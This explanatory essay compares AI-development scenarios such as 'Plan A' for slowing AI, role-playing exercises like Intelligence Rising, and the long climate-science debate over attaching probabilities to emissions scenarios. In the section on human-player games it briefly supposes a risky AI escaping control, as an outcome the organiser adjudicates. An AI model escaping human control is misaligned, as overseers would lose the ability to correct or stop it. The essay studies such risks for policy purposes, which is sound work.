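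Readers can therefore debate what a slowdown would lead to without first agreeing on whether one will happen. For example, in the online discussion of the plan, one critic argued that controls on data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that it could run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

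The condition is very demanding, because "America makes good choices" covers many decisions by several presidents and Congresses over 14 years. If ten of them are essential and each has an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is 11%. A commenter on the launch post doubted that American leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028, and asked why a government that did see it that way wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. Alexander also allows for some scepticism. He says the writers explain how politicians will find the will to act later in the story by pointing to trustworthy AI forecasters, who will advise them and the voters.

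People close to the industry expect a much shorter delay by default than the ten years Plan A requires. Qubit reports the result of a show of hands that Kokotajlo took from an audience in which about 40% worked at leading AI companies. The typical answer was that the leading company would be three months ahead and would give up one month of that lead for safety. The poll covered only a company acting alone, so the answers don't contradict the plan, but they suggest it won't happen unless people do something unusual.

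No single reader can make America choose well. A president could make some of the choices and a senator could vote on a few, but most other people could only campaign. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040*, one reader wondered who such scenarios are for, since much of this one seemed too strange to persuade a politician.

To choose a plan, a government would also need equally detailed accounts of the alternatives. The scenario contains shorter accounts of some, including Plan S, which one participant in the discussion described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. According to the discussion, one writer at the AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A. But the shorter accounts are less detailed and end ambiguously, whereas Plan A has more than a dozen supplements. A reader might prefer Plan A only because its writers have worked out how it ends.

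### Exercises with human players

Scenario writers have to imagine what every company and government would do, and they can also ask people to play those roles. In these exercises, each player or team gets a position, some information and goals, then decides what to do, and an organiser works out the consequences. The AI Futures Project based *AI 2027* partly on about 25 such exercises.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running games of this kind about AI. Teams play AI companies and governments, develop increasingly powerful systems, and can negotiate with, compete against or spy on each other. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what its organisers had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams often made the situation less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered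 a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

Exercises like this have an advantage over any race model in which the modeller lists the options, because human players can propose a merger, leak a document or offer a deal that the organisers never considered. Players also argue, change their minds and misread each other, so an exercise includes some of the deliberation that critics may say an equation leaves out.

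The players make only the choices, though. The organiser decides whether a risky AI escapes control or an inspection catches a cheat. Rules that make cheating easy to hide will make agreements collapse more often. Forty-three games are therefore some evidence about how people behave in a race, but almost none about how dangerous the technology is.

The games are also limited evidence about behaviour. Suppose players reached an agreement in half of the 43 games. If the games were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the rate for games of this kind would probably lie between 35% and 65%. That margin covers only chance differences between games and leaves out the difference between volunteers and a president who might lose an election or a war. Volunteers may take risks because nothing is at stake, or cooperate because they know the game is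 meant to teach them about danger.

Organisers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. They might choose half the groups by lottery, give them a reliable way to verify that a rival has stopped training, and compare how often each half agrees to pause. The lottery would ensure that the groups with verification were not just the more trusting ones, so the comparison would show the effect of verification, at least among these players. With 20 groups in each half, a rise from 30% without verification to 70% with it would be clear, but a rise from 30% to 40% could easily be luck.

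Even a single game can help the people who take part, although its result isn't a forecast. An official who has seen an agreement fail in a game because nobody planned inspections may think about inspections earlier next time.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have argued about assigning probabilities to human choices for more than 25 years. To project warming, they need estimates of future emissions, which depend on population, wealth and the technologies people use. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios from six computer models in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and assigned none of them a probability. The report recommends scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood. It describes the uncertainty from factors that researchers left out through ignorance as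 impossible to quantify. The scenarios assumed no new climate policies, much as the AI Futures Model assumes that nobody slows AI down.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected the following year in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people need to know how likely warming is in order to combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his worry that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely.

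Treating the scenarios as equally likely gives different answers depending on whether people count individual scenarios or families of scenarios. The 40 scenarios belong to four families with 17, 9, 8 and 6 members. The largest family has a 43% chance if each scenario is equally likely, but 25% if each family is. The difference comes from how many versions of each family researchers happened to produce, which has nothing to do with what people will choose.

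Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They thought probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on human choices, which nobody can repeat and which people may change in response to the scenarios. The IPCC's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was well enough established to pass review.

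This is a good reason to present such probabilities as considered judgements rather than measurements. Two groups of researchers soon made such judgements, estimating 90% ranges for warming between 1990 and 2100 of 1.1 to 4.5°C and 1.7 to 4.9°C. According to the IPCC, Schneider and others also argued that if experts refuse to give probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own without the techniques experts use to control bias. Their opponents answered that the models themselves were in dispute, so a precise probability could hide how little anyone knew.

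Whether scenarios should come with probabilities depends partly on who uses them. Suppose a coastal town can spend an extra $50 million on a higher sea wall, which would prevent $200 million of damage if world emissions stay high and none if they fall. The higher wall is worth its cost if the chance of high emissions is above 25%. The town has almost no influence on world emissions, so it needs an estimate of that chance, and scenarios without probabilities would leave it to guess. A conference of the largest emitters is choosing the emissions path, so it needs to know how each path would affect the climate.

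Researchers also disagree about how to build the forecasts. *Pictures, scenarios or probabilities* (Hulme, 2004) discusses different ways to portray dangerous climate change. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) contrast two main methods. In a probabilistic forecast, researchers estimate a best guess and a range for every parameter, and the model combines them into a range of outcomes. In a storyline, they start with a description of how society might develop and choose values that fit it. A storyline prevents combinations that make no sense. If someone forecasting AI development drew spending growth and government policy independently, for example, some simulated futures would combine a strict worldwide moratorium with record spending on training runs. A probabilistic model can avoid this too, but only if somebody estimates how the parameters are related.

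Later climate scenarios kept the choices visible but still had no probabilities. The four "representative concentration pathways" introduced around 2010 differ in how strongly human activity heats the planet by 2100. The "shared socioeconomic pathways" that followed describe five ways society might develop without new climate policies, such as growing rivalry between regions. Researchers then add climate targets of different strictness to each. Readers can compare the same society with and without a strong policy, so the result is close to a table of conditional forecasts. AI forecasters could make a similar table with technical assumptions in the columns and decisions in the rows, as in the small table for 3-fold and 6-fold technical gains.

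Users did supply their own probabilities, as Schneider had predicted. Many studies treated the highest of the four pathways, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", though its makers had not said it was the most likely. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading and asked for scenarios to include estimates of their likelihood. The IPCC's 2021 report still gave no probabilities, but it noted that researchers now considered emissions that high unlikely because of recent developments in energy. Solar power had become much cheaper by then, partly because governments had decided to subsidise it. Governments made most of those decisions after the first 40 scenarios were published in 2000, so any probabilities published with the scenarios would have needed revising.
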